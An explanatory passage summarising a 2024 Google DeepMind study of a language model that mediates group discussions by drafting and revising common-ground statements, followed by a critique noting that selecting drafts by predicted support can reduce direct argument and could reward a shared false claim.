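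In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a model that mediates discussions in small groups. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafts several statements of common ground, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the ones likely to win the most support. Members criticise the winning draft, and the model revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together. The most successful statements reflected the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's opinion.

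Real people take part in the method and can reject a draft that misrepresents them. But they gave their opinions and criticisms to the model instead of arguing with one another directly, so they had less chance to hear the best case against their own view. The model also chose drafts by how much support they would win, so if everyone in a group believed the same false claim about young voters, a statement that repeated it could have done very well.
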